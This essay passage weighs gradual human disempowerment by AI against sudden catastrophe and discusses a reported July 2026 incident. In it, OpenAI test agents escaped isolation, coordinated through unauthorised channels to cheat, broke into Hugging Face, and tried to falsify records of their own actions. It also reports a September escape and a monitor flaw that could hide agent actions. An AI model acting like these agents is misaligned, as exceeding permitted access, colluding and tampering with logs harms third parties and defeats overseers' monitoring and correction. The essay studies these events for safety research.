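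People also lose the means of forcing a change. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts work because governments need the money. Using one institution to repair another can make matters worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they lose some of their influence over the state because they depend on it for income and it no longer depends on their taxes.

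A society could therefore reverse any one of these changes while its other institutions still answered to people, but it could not reverse them all once no institution did. As in Bostrom's argument, the loss becomes permanent because nobody has the power to correct it, but here no AI has to seize that power.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, although they think people can still intervene. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and speeding up democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, since the more a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it. They also quote Andrew Critch, Krueger's co-author in 2020, who gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result. His estimate is far above the median estimate for all routes to disaster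 in AI Impacts' latest survey.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the public only looks on in both accounts. The accounts include many ways for one harm to worsen another, but almost none for people to notice the harm and push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

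These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but weaker reasons to think people would stop it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. They also had an advantage that later protesters might lack, because their employers still needed human labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments suppress unrest before it spreads. Resistance would have the best chance early on, but many people might still be growing richer then and see little reason to resist.

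Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička imagines one political bloc of people whose income depends on AI and another of people who have lost their work to it. He suggests that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Such a conflict could be the shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

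Another objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that states often serve people whose work they do not need. Pensioners have considerable influence in most democracies, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway's democratic institutions are older than its oil industry, and pensioners vote in countries that still depend on other citizens' work. These examples show that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them, but not how long they would last if nearly everyone's work became unnecessary.

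### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both kinds of slow catastrophe are still hypothetical, but an attack in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether people can learn about dangerous AI by trial and error. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they bypassed both restrictions, began working together, and obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

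No person directed the attack, and it did not help the agents pass the test. Many already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them. The tasks were also unusually hard, and agents that could not solve one honestly rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

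OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company examining what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to help each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and did not pay for the work. The agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the company's planned repairs.

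OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Its agents first left an unauthorised message for one another on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team saw such messages and forbidden internet use. In early July the agents' activity caused part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to fail. The staff who repaired it did not realise what the agents had been doing, so they restarted the tests. By 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert led the company to investigate.

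### The pauses in training

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

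In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it, paused training again and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found some, through previously unknown flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

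The agents' behaviour in July was not an isolated lapse. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It adds that METR and Redwood found several more weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

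### What a recoverable failure can teach

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". On the hopeful reading, trial and error worked roughly as it does after an air crash, since the harm was limited, investigators found out much of what had happened, and the company changed its methods. Bostrom had expected developers to blame a lack of intelligence, but OpenAI blamed the agents' aims as well as its own security. It began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also found that, in the same kind of test, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products.

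A pessimist can reply that people learned from the July agents only because they could still stop them. A superintelligence with a decisive advantage could prevent both the shutdown and the investigation, so people might be helpless against it even if they had learned a good deal from smaller failures.

The investigators found some support for this worry. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the records contained small, obvious tests of one method for doing so. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But investigators rely on the same records, so an agent trying to deceive people would have good reason to tamper with them more carefully.

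Such accidents can still teach something about more powerful systems. The attack showed that OpenAI had not used its best monitors on a dangerous test, and that it did not discover the break-in until about eight weeks after a warning was seen in late May. These facts concern the company, so they matter whichever model it tests next. The weakness of the hopeful reading is that people must learn such lessons before anyone builds a system that nobody can stop.

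Trial and error faces a different difficulty if people lose control gradually, because there may be no accident to investigate. Each step can look like a success, with lower costs and better service. OpenAI's response to the July attack is a small example. The company expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This may well be safer, since people cannot follow 1,200 agents in real time, but it also gives AI systems part of the job of correcting AI, for the kind of sensible, local reason that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

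### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

If developers learn from small failures in time, the changes they make should last. OpenAI would keep paying for the extra monitoring after public attention had moved on, other developers would adopt similar measures without having an accident of their own, and the delay between a warning and a response would shrink. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI contained the September escape and stopped training, but the escape happened only weeks after the company had begun tightening its security. Pauses of two weeks and 11 days show that a company can stop, but not that it would stop for a year if the repairs took that long.

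It also matters whether more capable systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. Before testing each new model, engineers could write down which failures they expect and how often. Small failures would be a useful guide to larger ones if these predictions held over several generations, but the pessimists would have the better case if each new model passed the old tests and then failed in a way nobody had predicted. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring after investigating the attack, so a fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour the engineers had never seen.

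Signs that a system interferes with correction would be the most important evidence and the hardest to interpret. If monitors caught fewer agents hiding their actions, the agents could have improved or become better at hiding. Outsiders could help determine which by secretly planting misbehaviour and recording how much of it the monitors catch. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether a developer's planned repairs deal with the cause. Investigators could not assess the repairs in the July investigation because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

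To measure gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking wages as a share of national income, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. Actual reversals would be better evidence of that. If institutions often returned work to people after AI had done it badly, Jedlička's confidence in resistance would look justified. If such reversals became rarer and more expensive as dependence grew, the loss would be getting harder to undo. A government could test this by running its tax office without AI for one week each year and recording how much of the work its staff could still do.
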